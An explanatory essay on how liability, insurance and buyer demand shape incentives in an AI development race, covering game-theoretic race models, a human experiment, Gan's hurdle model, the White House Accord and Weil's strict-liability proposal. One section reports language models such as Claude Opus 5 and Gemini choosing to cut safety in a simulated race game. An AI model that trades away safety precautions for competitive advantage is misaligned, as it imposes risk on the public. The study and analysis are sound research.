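# How liability, insurance and buyer demand change the incentives in an AI race

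## What race models assume about the cost of cutting safety

In an AI race, companies or states compete to build and release more capable AI systems before their rivals do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, treats this competition as a risk in its own right, because developers in a hurry are more likely to release unsafe or error-prone systems. Testing takes time and money, so a developer that tests less can move sooner, and the developer that gets ahead may gain extra profit or a market position that later entrants cannot easily challenge. Much of the harm from a failure may fall on third parties, people who neither bought nor used the product. Risk that a developer creates but others bear is a hazard externality, and the developer does not take it into account. The likely result is unsafe deployment, which means releasing or running a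 system with less precaution than its expected harm to everyone would justify.

Courts, insurers and customers can make a developer bear some of the cost of the harm it causes. Courts can order it to pay compensation, insurers can raise its premiums or refuse to cover it, and customers can leave. A bad reputation also makes new customers harder to win. Cutting safety becomes unprofitable only if these costs exceed what the developer gains from it, and researchers have used race models to try to work out that gain.

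A race model is a formal model in which developers compete to be first and can go faster by spending less on safety. Each developer makes the choice with the highest payoff, which is its total gains minus its losses, given what its rivals do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the approach builds on economists' models of patent races from around 1980. Much of the later work follows the pattern of two early models of AI development.

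### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so each unit of safety slows a team by one unit. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone.

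A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The authors call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that shaves a small amount ε off its safety raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the cut brings in about εse/μ. Against this stands the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The two sides balance at s = μ/(en), and there no team gains by moving alone. (If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety.)

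With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. If e = 1 and the two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, and the average risk rises from 50% to 67%.

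The teams in this model choose only s. The modellers set n, μ, e and the value of a disaster, which matters most for liability. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, including the one that caused it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) note this assumption in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and suggest a case that would fit it, a disaster that leads to a complete ban on the technology. A court award would not fit, because only the team at fault pays it. To include one, the modellers would have to give that team a payoff below 0.

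Who bears the loss can matter more than how large it is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a later model of the same kind, includes the same catastrophe loss in every player's payoff, whether that player deploys or waits. The loss cancels out when a player compares the two choices, so in this model players race however large the catastrophe is. A loss that falls only on the developer responsible does not cancel out, so it can affect the decision even if it is smaller.

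### A race in many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single finish with a repeated game that includes a market. In each of W rounds, a team plays SAFE or UNSAFE, and the teams divide a market benefit b in proportion to their speed. A SAFE team pays a safety cost c and moves at speed 1, while an UNSAFE team does not pay c and moves at a speed s greater than 1 (s now stands for speed). The first team to finish all the rounds wins the prize B, and teams that finish together share it.

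UNSAFE play carries two dangers. With probability q in each round, others find out about the neglect and refuse the product, so that the team earns nothing in that round and a SAFE rival collects all of b. And with probability p, a team that has been UNSAFE throughout suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Before that second danger enters, a team's payoff in one round is:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
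|---|---|---|
| **Team plays SAFE** | b/2 − c | (1 − q) × b/(s + 1) + q × b − c |
| **Team plays UNSAFE** | (1 − q) × sb/(s + 1) | (1 − q²) × b/2 |

With the values Han and colleagues use (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5) and no chance of discovery, two SAFE teams earn 1 each. If one switches to UNSAFE, it earns 2.4 and its rival earns 0.6.

Teams in this model copy strategies that have done well rather than calculating an optimum. A strategy prevails if it spreads more easily through a population using the other strategy than the other spreads through a population using it. When the prize is close and large, so that B/W far exceeds b, only the prize matters. Two SAFE teams each get half of it. Two UNSAFE teams also each get half, but they win it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Teams are therefore better off all being SAFE when p > 1 − 1/s. Whether SAFE prevails depends on the sum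 of a team's payoffs against each kind of opponent. A SAFE team gets half the prize against another SAFE team and nothing against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE team gets the whole prize against a SAFE team and half against another UNSAFE one, again s times as fast and with probability 1 − p of keeping it. SAFE therefore prevails only when p > 1 − 1/(3s), which is a higher threshold.

At s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. In the range between them, which the paper calls the dilemma zone, all teams would do better with precautions but abandon them anyway. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because one UNSAFE team is enough to win.

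When the prize is far off, everyday earnings matter most, and the risk of being caught neglecting safety starts to matter. On the same figures, if neglect is never discovered, teams that always play SAFE prevail over teams that never do only when the chance of disaster exceeds 64%. If neglect is discovered in half of all rounds, they prevail at any chance of disaster, even zero. Teams that start with SAFE and then copy their rival's last move do better when discovery is rare. If neglect is never discovered, they need a chance of disaster of only 25% to prevail.

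These thresholds look very high for something called a disaster because an UNSAFE team can lose what it has gained but can never end below zero, so it never pays damages. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the disaster harms the rival too, and the thresholds for a close prize did not change. Neither version includes the public. The paper defines "social welfare" as the average payoff of the racing teams, and its recommendation to encourage risk-taking in some conditions depends on that definition.

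A team also loses little if it is discovered cutting safety. In one version of the game, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market 4, so the lost sales are at most a small fraction of the prize. Extending the penalty to sales in later rounds changed nothing when the prize was close. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which builds on the same game, also treats discovery as customers declining to adopt the product.

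The costs that courts, insurers and buyers impose would enter the two models at different points:

| Cost to the developer | In Armstrong and colleagues' model | In Han and colleagues' game |
|---|---|---|
| Court award | A payoff below 0 for the team that caused the disaster | A loss on top of the gains that disaster wipes out |
| Premium that depends on care | A charge for choosing a low s, due whether or not the team wins | A charge on UNSAFE in each round, which offsets the saved c |
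| Lost customers | A smaller prize for a careless winner | Loss of b on discovery, and a real deterrent to a close race only if B goes too |
| Damaged reputation | A smaller prize, or a lower chance of keeping it | A lower b in later rounds, or a higher q if buyers watch more closely |

Later models added penalties of this kind. Neither of the original models includes a court or an insurer, and only Han and colleagues' game includes customers who can leave.

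### Why most industries do not race to the bottom

Drug companies and carmakers also profit from reaching the market first, yet unsafe products are not the norm in either industry. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield tried to explain this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, one of the companies in the race. They think the most plausible explanation is that established industries already pay for more of the damage they do. Buyers avoid unsafe goods or pay less for them, injured people sue, and regulators fine companies or ban products. Together these pressures raise the lowest level to which competition can push safety. The paper leaves room for other explanations, including that being first may not be the best strategy in a technological race.

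The model is a game between two companies, each of which either develops responsibly or does not. A company takes care if care has the higher expected payoff, given how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. Customers who pay more for safe products raise the payoff from care, even when the rival takes none. Liability lowers the payoff from cutting safety, whether or not the rival cuts it too. Regulation either removes the careless option or attaches a fine to it. These pressures also change what the companies expect of each other, because a company that sees its rival facing them has more reason to trust it to be careful.

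Askell and colleagues doubted that customers, liability and regulation gave AI companies a strong enough incentive to build safe systems. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network for safety, any more than airline passengers can inspect aviation software, and even the developer may not be able to predict its failures. Many of the people AI systems harm are not customers. For example, a biased tool for pre-trial risk assessment harms defendants, but the court system buys it. Some harms are too diffuse to attribute to one company, and others could be larger than any company or insurer could cover. Companies can also relocate to avoid national regulation. If progress came in a sudden leap, a company might secure its advantage before customers or courts reacted.

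Much of their argument also depends on a first-mover advantage that may not exist. They cite research finding that companies that enter a market late often do better than pioneers, since they can learn from the pioneers' spending and mistakes. They present their analysis as a study of the pessimistic cases, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

Opinion has since divided on how strong market demand for safety is. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition to release models has created strong incentives to build better tools for making them behave as intended. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, but less reassuring about rare failures that hurt other people. These incentives also do not reach every firm. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months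 after Anthropic, a rival developer, published one.

### Is competition a premise or a result?

If law and custom set the payoffs, they help create the race, and some of the literature overlooks this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, states that competitive pressures "systematically undermine safety investments when speed provides decisive advantages". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) calls race dynamics "natural" given the possible returns.

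Critics object to inferring incentives from behaviour. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, points out that even if many people are building AI very fast, going very fast may not be their best selfish move, because they may be mistaken about their interests. The distinction matters because people who believe that their rivals will try to win no matter what have an excuse for imposing risks on others and for not trying to coordinate.

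The prize is also open to question. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but did not change the balance of power between countries. Every developed country now has it. This argument depends on AI being an ordinary transformative technology, and it applies more to governments than to companies, since a company might cut corners on safety to win a fortune like Edison's.

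The political version of the criticism bears most directly on liability. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law review article, examines how companies and governments use the idea of a race between nations to argue for dismantling safety oversight. Lawfare reports that people in the US Congress and in industry use competition with China in the same way. Belief in a race can then help to create one, because legislators who take the race as given remove the rules that would have made racing expensive. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard a period of "safety chaos" as normal for a new technology until regulation catches up, as it did in American meatpacking and coal mining. These examples support the claim that institutions end such periods, but they also imply that institutions act after people have been injured,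 which is tolerable only if society can recover from the injuries.

Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, defines competitive pressure as how much a competitor's chance of winning rises when it invests more in winning and its rivals' investment stays the same. The pressure is zero in a lottery or for a competitor so far ahead that effort makes no difference, but it can be high between close rivals. Dafoe grants that competition leads developers to provide whatever safety helps win customers. The danger he sees is that they will neglect safety that doesn't. He adds that an externality makes this problem worse but isn't needed for it. In an auction where every bidder pays its bid, win or lose, bidders waste resources even though each bears its own costs. Similarly, a developer that improves its chance of winning reduces its rivals' chances, so the industry as a whole invests too much in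 winning.

Newer models also derive the race instead of assuming it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster permanently ends the profits of both competing firms. The paper shows that at intermediate levels of hazard two outcomes are stable: both firms race, or both pause whenever their systems get somewhat ahead of what safety research can handle. A greater hazard, faster progress in safety and firms that care more about the future all favour pausing. This does not contradict the model in which the size of a shared catastrophe cancels out, because that model varies the size of a common loss, while this one varies how likely a firm's own future profits are to end.

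The older models can also include institutions. Bova and colleagues added to Armstrong and colleagues' model a contract under which the winner gives a share of its profits to good causes. The contract leads teams to take more care because it narrows the gap between winning and losing, which works like a fall in enmity. The part of the burden that reduces winners' and losers' payoffs in the same proportion has no effect on safety. So the critics are right that the early models take the rules as given, but this is a choice of inputs that anyone can change, as the modellers say. They still disagree about the size of the inputs.

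### An invented example

This example uses invented figures to show how the prize, the savings and the harm affect a developer's decision. Cutting safety work before a release raises the developer's chance of winning a prize of 100 by 15 percentage points, which is worth 15 on average. It also saves 2 in costs, for a total expected gain of 17. But the cut adds a 1% chance of causing 5,000 in harm to third parties, an expected harm of 50. A developer that pays for none of that harm would still cut the safety work.

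Two legal rules could make a developer pay for harm it causes. Negligence makes it liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability applies even if it was careful. If the developer expects to pay the full 5,000 whenever the harm occurs, cutting testing costs it 50 on average and earns it 17, so it keeps testing.

However, the developer is rarely certain to have to pay in full. Victims have to show that the system caused their loss, and under negligence they also have to show what reasonable care would have been, which is hard for a technology whose failures its own makers cannot predict. Liability deters the developer only if its chance of having to pay exceeds 17/50, or 34%. If it expects to pay in one case out of three, it still gains slightly by cutting safety.

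Now suppose the developer's assets are only 1,000. It is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages it would owe, and harm beyond its assets does not deter it. The expected cost of the cut falls from 50 to 10, which leaves a profit of 7. Better evidence or a stricter rule would not help, because the figure of 10 already assumes that the developer pays every time. It would need assets of more than 1,700 before liability alone could stop it. Askell and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, saying that a company can be expected to give too little weight to catastrophes when its ability to pay caps its losses. Some legal proposals try to make developers pay before a catastrophe happens, and nuclear power law relies on compulsory insurance.

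Insurance can make a developer bear the full expected cost of cutting its testing, or none of it. If an insurer covers the whole 5,000 and charges a developer 50 more for cutting its testing, the developer pays for the full expected harm in advance. But a firm that can lose no more than 1,000 has little reason to buy such a policy, because it would pay 50 to avoid an expected loss of 10. And if the insurer cannot observe testing and charges everyone the same, an insured developer pays nothing extra for the cut and gains the whole 17. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else will bear part of the loss. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that developers could jointly own an insurance company and police one another through it, which might reduce moral hazard.

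Buyers could also close the gap of 7. A 10% chance that customers learn of the cut and withdraw business worth more than 70 would be enough, even without a disaster or a lawsuit. This only works if customers can find out about the cut and care about it, and if the loss is large relative to the prize, which it never is in Han and colleagues' close race.

The 15-point gain assumes that rivals keep testing. If they make the same cut, the advantage disappears, and every developer runs the added risk for a saving of 2. Full liability does not correct for this, because it makes a developer pay for the harm it does to victims but not for the prize it takes from competitors. If the expected harm were 10 instead of 50, a developer that paid for all of it would still gain 7 by making the cut. Developers and victims together would lose 8, leaving aside any benefit from earlier release.

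## Models that make racing developers bear more of the risk

In the invented example above, a developer that pays for all the harm it does to victims can still gain by taking the prize from its rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how much of a race comes from risk that developers do not pay for and how much from the contest for the prize.

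### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's model has three AI developers, called labs. Each has a stock of compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that doubles every six months, and it decides what share to use for making its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that put half of their compute into capability research finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe on the way. A catastrophe is an AI failure or loss of control that destroys what all three labs have at stake, whichever lab causes it.

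Some of the danger comes from using a powerful system, which adds risk every month. The rest comes from training a stronger one, which adds risk with each increase in capability. Safety knowledge grows with time and reduces both. Slower research therefore means that labs know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at that level, which adds risk.

The model measures danger by the cumulative hazard H, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the race. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. The value of a month, V, is the fall in H from one more month of delay. At the racing pace, a month's extra safety knowledge lowers H by 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by 0.026. Allowing for rounding, the net fall is 0.083, which appears in the paper as 8.3%. If all three labs took one month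 longer, the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75% to about 73%.

### Why a racing lab refuses to wait

A lab that delays alone gets only a third of this benefit, because its system accounts for a third of the industry's hazard. Its profits also arrive a month later, which at an interest rate of 3% a year costs it 0.25% of their value.

A lab that falls behind also becomes less likely to win the prize. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. When three labs are level and one falls back by a month, its chance of winning drops by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. The prize is worth 3B, where B is the lab's value without it. With a one-in-three chance of winning, the lab's expected stake is 2B. Losing 1.67 points lowers that stake by 0.05B, or 2.5%.

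So the lab waits only if a third of V is at least 0.25% + 2.5%, which means that V must be at least 8.25%. With N labs, a monthly interest rate r, and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's total value (half, in this case), the same reasoning gives

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

and, after multiplying by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the hurdle, which is how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard before a racing lab accepts the delay. Under a common rule that sets one pace for every lab, the hurdle is only r, because the labs count all of the hazard and one of them wins the prize whatever the pace. The hazard externality, the danger each lab creates for the others, raises the hurdle by (N − 1)r, or 0.5%. The contest for the prize adds κ(N − 1)π, or 7.5%. In the baseline, V rises with the share of compute spent on research, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

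### Taking away the externality or the contest

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The two approximate figures in the table follow from other results in the paper.

| | Hurdle at 75% risk, per month | Research share at 75% risk | Chance of catastrophe | Research share at 25% risk | Chance of catastrophe |
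|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Racing without the externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% | 3.1% | about 8% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% | 5.2% | about 10% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% | 0.72% | 4% |

In the baseline, removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, and removing the externality alone closes 61%. These figures sum to more than 100% because each force strengthens the other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates will give up a given advantage only for three times as much safety. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap when averaged over both orders of removal.

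At the lower risk, removing the externality closes 80% of the gap and removing the contest closes 69%. On average, the externality now accounts for slightly more than half of the gap. A month of delay at the racing pace is worth only 1.7% in this version, so a contest worth about 1% a month is enough to explain why labs still spend half their compute on research.

Much of this depends on the inputs Gan chose. Nobody has measured κ, so he assumed that racing labs spend 50% of their compute on research and chose the κ that produces that share. The contest's part of the hurdle is therefore whatever remains after accounting for discounting and the externality. No value of κ produces the 50% share if the full-speed risk is below about 12%, or if the race lasts less than about 13 months. The paper cites surveys in which AI researchers give a median risk of 5 to 10%, although those surveys do not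 assume a race at full speed.

Labs also race less when the prize is smaller. If it makes up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, with κ unchanged, labs cut research to 8% of their compute and the risk falls to 49%. Buyers might be able to shrink the prize this way, but the model leaves out what customers pay for services during the race. Each lab races harder when there are more competitors. Two labs each spend 11% of their compute on research and face a 53% risk, while four each spend 95% and face an 81% risk.

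### Adding damages owed to the public

Even a lab that takes full account of its hazard in this model counts only the labs' losses, because the common rule maximises their joint profit. The 6% risk under that rule therefore does not reflect the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Including damages owed to the public would require adding a term to the model.

An ordinary court award would add no incentive here, because a catastrophe leaves the lab with nothing to pay with. The lab would have to pay beforehand, for example through an insurance premium. The paper does not calculate how large that payment would have to be, but the hurdle gives a rough idea. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the public m times what one lab has at stake, and each lab pays in advance for the expected harm from its own research. Each lab then counts its hazard 1 + m times, and its hurdle falls to 8.25%/(1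 + m). The hurdle is 2.75% when m = 2, the same as without the externality, and 0.25% when m = 32, the same as under the common rule.

So making labs pay in full for public harm could slow this race even though they would still compete for the prize. But with m = 32, each lab's premium would be roughly 60% of its stake even at the slow pace. The calculation assumes that an insurer can see each lab's hazard and price it exactly.

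A charge on only one lab would reduce the risk much less. If one lab voluntarily slows to the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction only 27% as large as when the rule binds all three labs.

### More safety effort and the White House Accord

A rule that requires more safety research also reduces risk less than it first appears to. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 10% of compute, racing labs increase capability research from 50% to 59%, and the risk falls from 75% to 67.5%. With a safety share of 25%, capability research rises to 75% and the risk is still 54%.

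Labs speed up because better safety work leaves less danger for a month of delay to remove. The hurdle stays at 8.25% because it doesn't depend on safety effort, so labs go faster until a month of delay again reduces the risk by that much or they run out of compute. Gan also tried making safety research 25% more productive. This would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed, but they race faster and the risk falls only to 66%.

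This effect is probably too large in the model when the safety share is high. A lab that uses 25% of its compute for safety and 75% for capability has none left for customers. The lab loses nothing by this in the model, but a real company needs revenue from customers to pay for its chips.

Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

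- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from breaking into technical systems
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

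The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though its text allows that the steps could later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement names no common auditor or single testing method. The agreement sets no penalties and does not limit how fast a company develops its systems.

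In the model, the accord therefore leaves the hurdle unchanged, and labs race as before. It can reduce risk only by increasing safety effort. Even if it led every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the risk would be 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set the pace. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, because each lab could still choose its own speed.

The model does not measure how well audits work, so it cannot rule out that they would catch a dangerous system before release. The accord's effect on payoffs still looks weak, because companies do not have to publish the audit results and buyers can hardly punish a failing they never hear about. The board's new duties might affect directors' insurance, but the accord sets no financial penalty for neglect.

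### Sanctions and rewards from rivals

Rivals can also punish one another. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) add this to their race game in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. A new kind of team always plays SAFE and slows down any rival that played UNSAFE in the previous round. It might report the rival to the authorities or the media, or refuse to work with it. Punishing a rival takes effort, so the punishing team slows down too.

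The sanction matters most in the dilemma zone, which covered chances of disaster between 33% and 78% in the earlier example. The paper first considers a sanction that slows both teams equally and is strong enough to stop them both. An UNSAFE team then wins nothing against a team that punishes it, so it can win only against another UNSAFE team. When the prize is large, the outcome depends only on whether two SAFE teams do better than two UNSAFE ones, which they do when the chance of disaster is 33% or higher. The sanction therefore removes the dilemma by making precautions prevail throughout the zone.

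A sanction that is stronger, or less of a burden on the team imposing it, can make teams too cautious. If a team could stop an UNSAFE rival while losing almost nothing itself, it would win the whole prize from that rival. Under the game's payoffs, SAFE play would then prevail at any chance of disaster, even below 33%, where all the teams would earn more by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation because it slows innovation that was worth its risk. As in their earlier paper, they leave out harm to the public, which would justify slowing down at lower levels of risk.

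A team that always plays SAFE can instead reward another SAFE team by giving up some of its own speed to help that team go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. In several scenarios, the paper finds that these rewards speed up development while keeping it safe, and avoid over-regulation. A buyer that gives contracts only to careful suppliers would have a similar effect if the extra revenue let them move faster.

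Both measures directly affect developers' speed, which determines who wins the prize. Damages take money from a developer but don't reduce its lead unless they are large enough to reduce its research. An order suspending a product is closer to the sanction in the game.

### What people did when the risk was their own

The models above assume that developers respond to payoffs, either by calculation or by copying success. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a race. SAFE moved a player forward 1 step and UNSAFE 1.5, and UNSAFE also paid more each round. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and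 tied players split the points.

Playing UNSAFE put a winner's own earnings at risk. A winner who had played UNSAFE in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of losing everything earned in the race. A winner who had played UNSAFE in half of the rounds faced half that risk. Losers kept their earnings no matter how often they had played UNSAFE.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han used to interpret the experiment. The table compares the model's main predictions with what people did from the second round on.

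| Maximum risk | People | UNSAFE choices by people | UNSAFE choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

The model predicts that UNSAFE play almost vanishes when the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%, but among human players it did not fall. This was the comparison Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance.

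The evidence from the 10% group, which was added later, is weaker. Its higher rate of UNSAFE play is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and is not significant in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. About 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups differed in more than the risk they faced. One figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference in play, but the averages and the regressions both show that people played UNSAFE less often at the higher risks.

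The rules of the game may explain part of this, because a penalty proportional to the amount of neglect gives little protection when a small amount wins the whole prize. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length under the rules, and the rival always plays SAFE. A player who also plays SAFE throughout ties and earns 59 points. Playing UNSAFE once is enough to win outright and, with a maximum risk of 90%, brings only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the player's expected earnings rise to about 99 points.

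People responded more to each other than to the risk. A player's odds of playing UNSAFE were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this was significant in only some versions of the analysis. Players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict how they played. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and they warn that the patterns do not establish cause.

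If companies behave like the players in the experiment, making one company pay more for its own risk would do little while its rivals keep cutting safety. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the players risked only their own winnings of a few pounds and had no victims to compensate, while a company has lawyers and accountants to work out its expected losses. The researchers list liability among the measures that later experiments should test.

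### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game and compared them with 340 of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people played UNSAFE 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

The models responded very differently to greater private risk. Claude Opus 5 played UNSAFE in almost every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. This matched the evolutionary model's prediction far more closely than people's choices did. The level of risk was also the best predictor of what two of the Gemini models did. GPT-5-nano rarely played UNSAFE, and its choices depended more on whether it was ahead or behind than on the risk. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most like the human players in one respect, because its opponent's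 last move was the best predictor of its next one.

Instructions affected the models' choices at least as much as payoffs did. When the researchers told a model to play an executive with a given appetite for risk, changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised UNSAFE play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tested the comprehension of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model can therefore play SAFE without having weighed the risk, so its choices are poor evidence of how a developer would respond to a larger penalty.

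## Weil's proposal: strict liability and damages for disasters that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, has proposed a way for courts to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, while they can still afford to.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, identifies two weaknesses in American tort law, which lets people sue for injuries and other wrongs apart from broken contracts. Negligence rules are too lenient on developers, and no court could collect damages for the worst disasters. He would therefore make developers strictly liable. If a small accident showed that a developer had taken a much larger risk, the court could add punitive damages to the compensation for the victim's loss. He would also require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems.

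### What developers already owe

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It covers any activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury to others, so it protects people who never bought or used the product. But victims must show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its system, caused the injury. Negligence law also seldom compensates people for purely financial loss or emotional distress. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer has no negligence claim under current doctrine.

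Product liability might help some of these victims, but no state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product. Product liability is also less strict than its reputation suggests. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains that people who blame a product's design usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury. That is close to having to show that the developer was careless. Product liability also applies only to commercial sellers, so it would not cover a dangerous system that a developer uses only internally.

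A third kind of liability is strict and covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil thinks courts could extend it to training and releasing advanced AI without radically changing the law, though he doesn't expect them to do so unprompted. Ramakrishnan sees more serious obstacles. Courts have generally refused to apply this rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, also excludes any activity in common use, and dangerous AI capabilities may soon be common.

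### The limits of reasonable care

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the way they treat a driver who runs someone over. Courts ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, if a developer runs all the standard tests and a user then gets around the safeguards to operate a huge internet scam, the developer will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

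Strict liability matters most for a technology that nobody knows how to make reliably safe. A developer that owes only reasonable care can stop at the usual precautions, whereas one that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to invent better ones, or to postpone a release until better tools exist.

Ramakrishnan thinks this reading of negligence is too narrow. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania case, the court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, the decision to release an AI system can itself be negligent. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its system's behaviour, and he thinks that argument would invite punitive damages. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable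 precautions.

The drug case is quite different from the one that worries Weil, because a drug that nobody should take has no benefits to weigh against its harm. A new AI system might be useful to millions of people and still carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, and a jury that hears about a careful testing programme may well find the release reasonable. Weil and Ramakrishnan agree more about obvious malfunctions, such as an AI agent that steals. In those cases, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the system's behaviour alone, which would give victims much of what strict liability offers.

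### Collecting for a disaster in advance

Strict liability makes a developer more likely to pay, but the developer cannot pay more than it has. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies currently cover at most around $10 billion, although his original paper assumed that firms could insure against losses of up to $1 trillion. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US regulators use, $10 billion would cover 1,000 deaths.

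Punitive damages can make up for harm that a wrongdoer would otherwise not pay for. If only one victim in ten sues, each award must be ten times that victim's harm for the wrongdoer to pay for all the harm. Weil applies this logic to disasters after which nobody could collect damages. When a system that risked such a disaster causes a smaller accident that the developer can afford to pay for, courts would add punitive damages for the risk.

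Let p be the chance of the disaster, L the loss it would cause, and q the chance of the smaller accident. The developer's expected share of the bill should be p × L, but it pays only if the smaller accident happens. The extra award D must therefore satisfy

q × D = p × L, so D = p × L/q.

Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, an expected loss of $100 million. If the same release has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident, the developer must owe $10 billion in extra damages for such an accident. The developer then expects to pay 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, on top of compensating the accident's victims.

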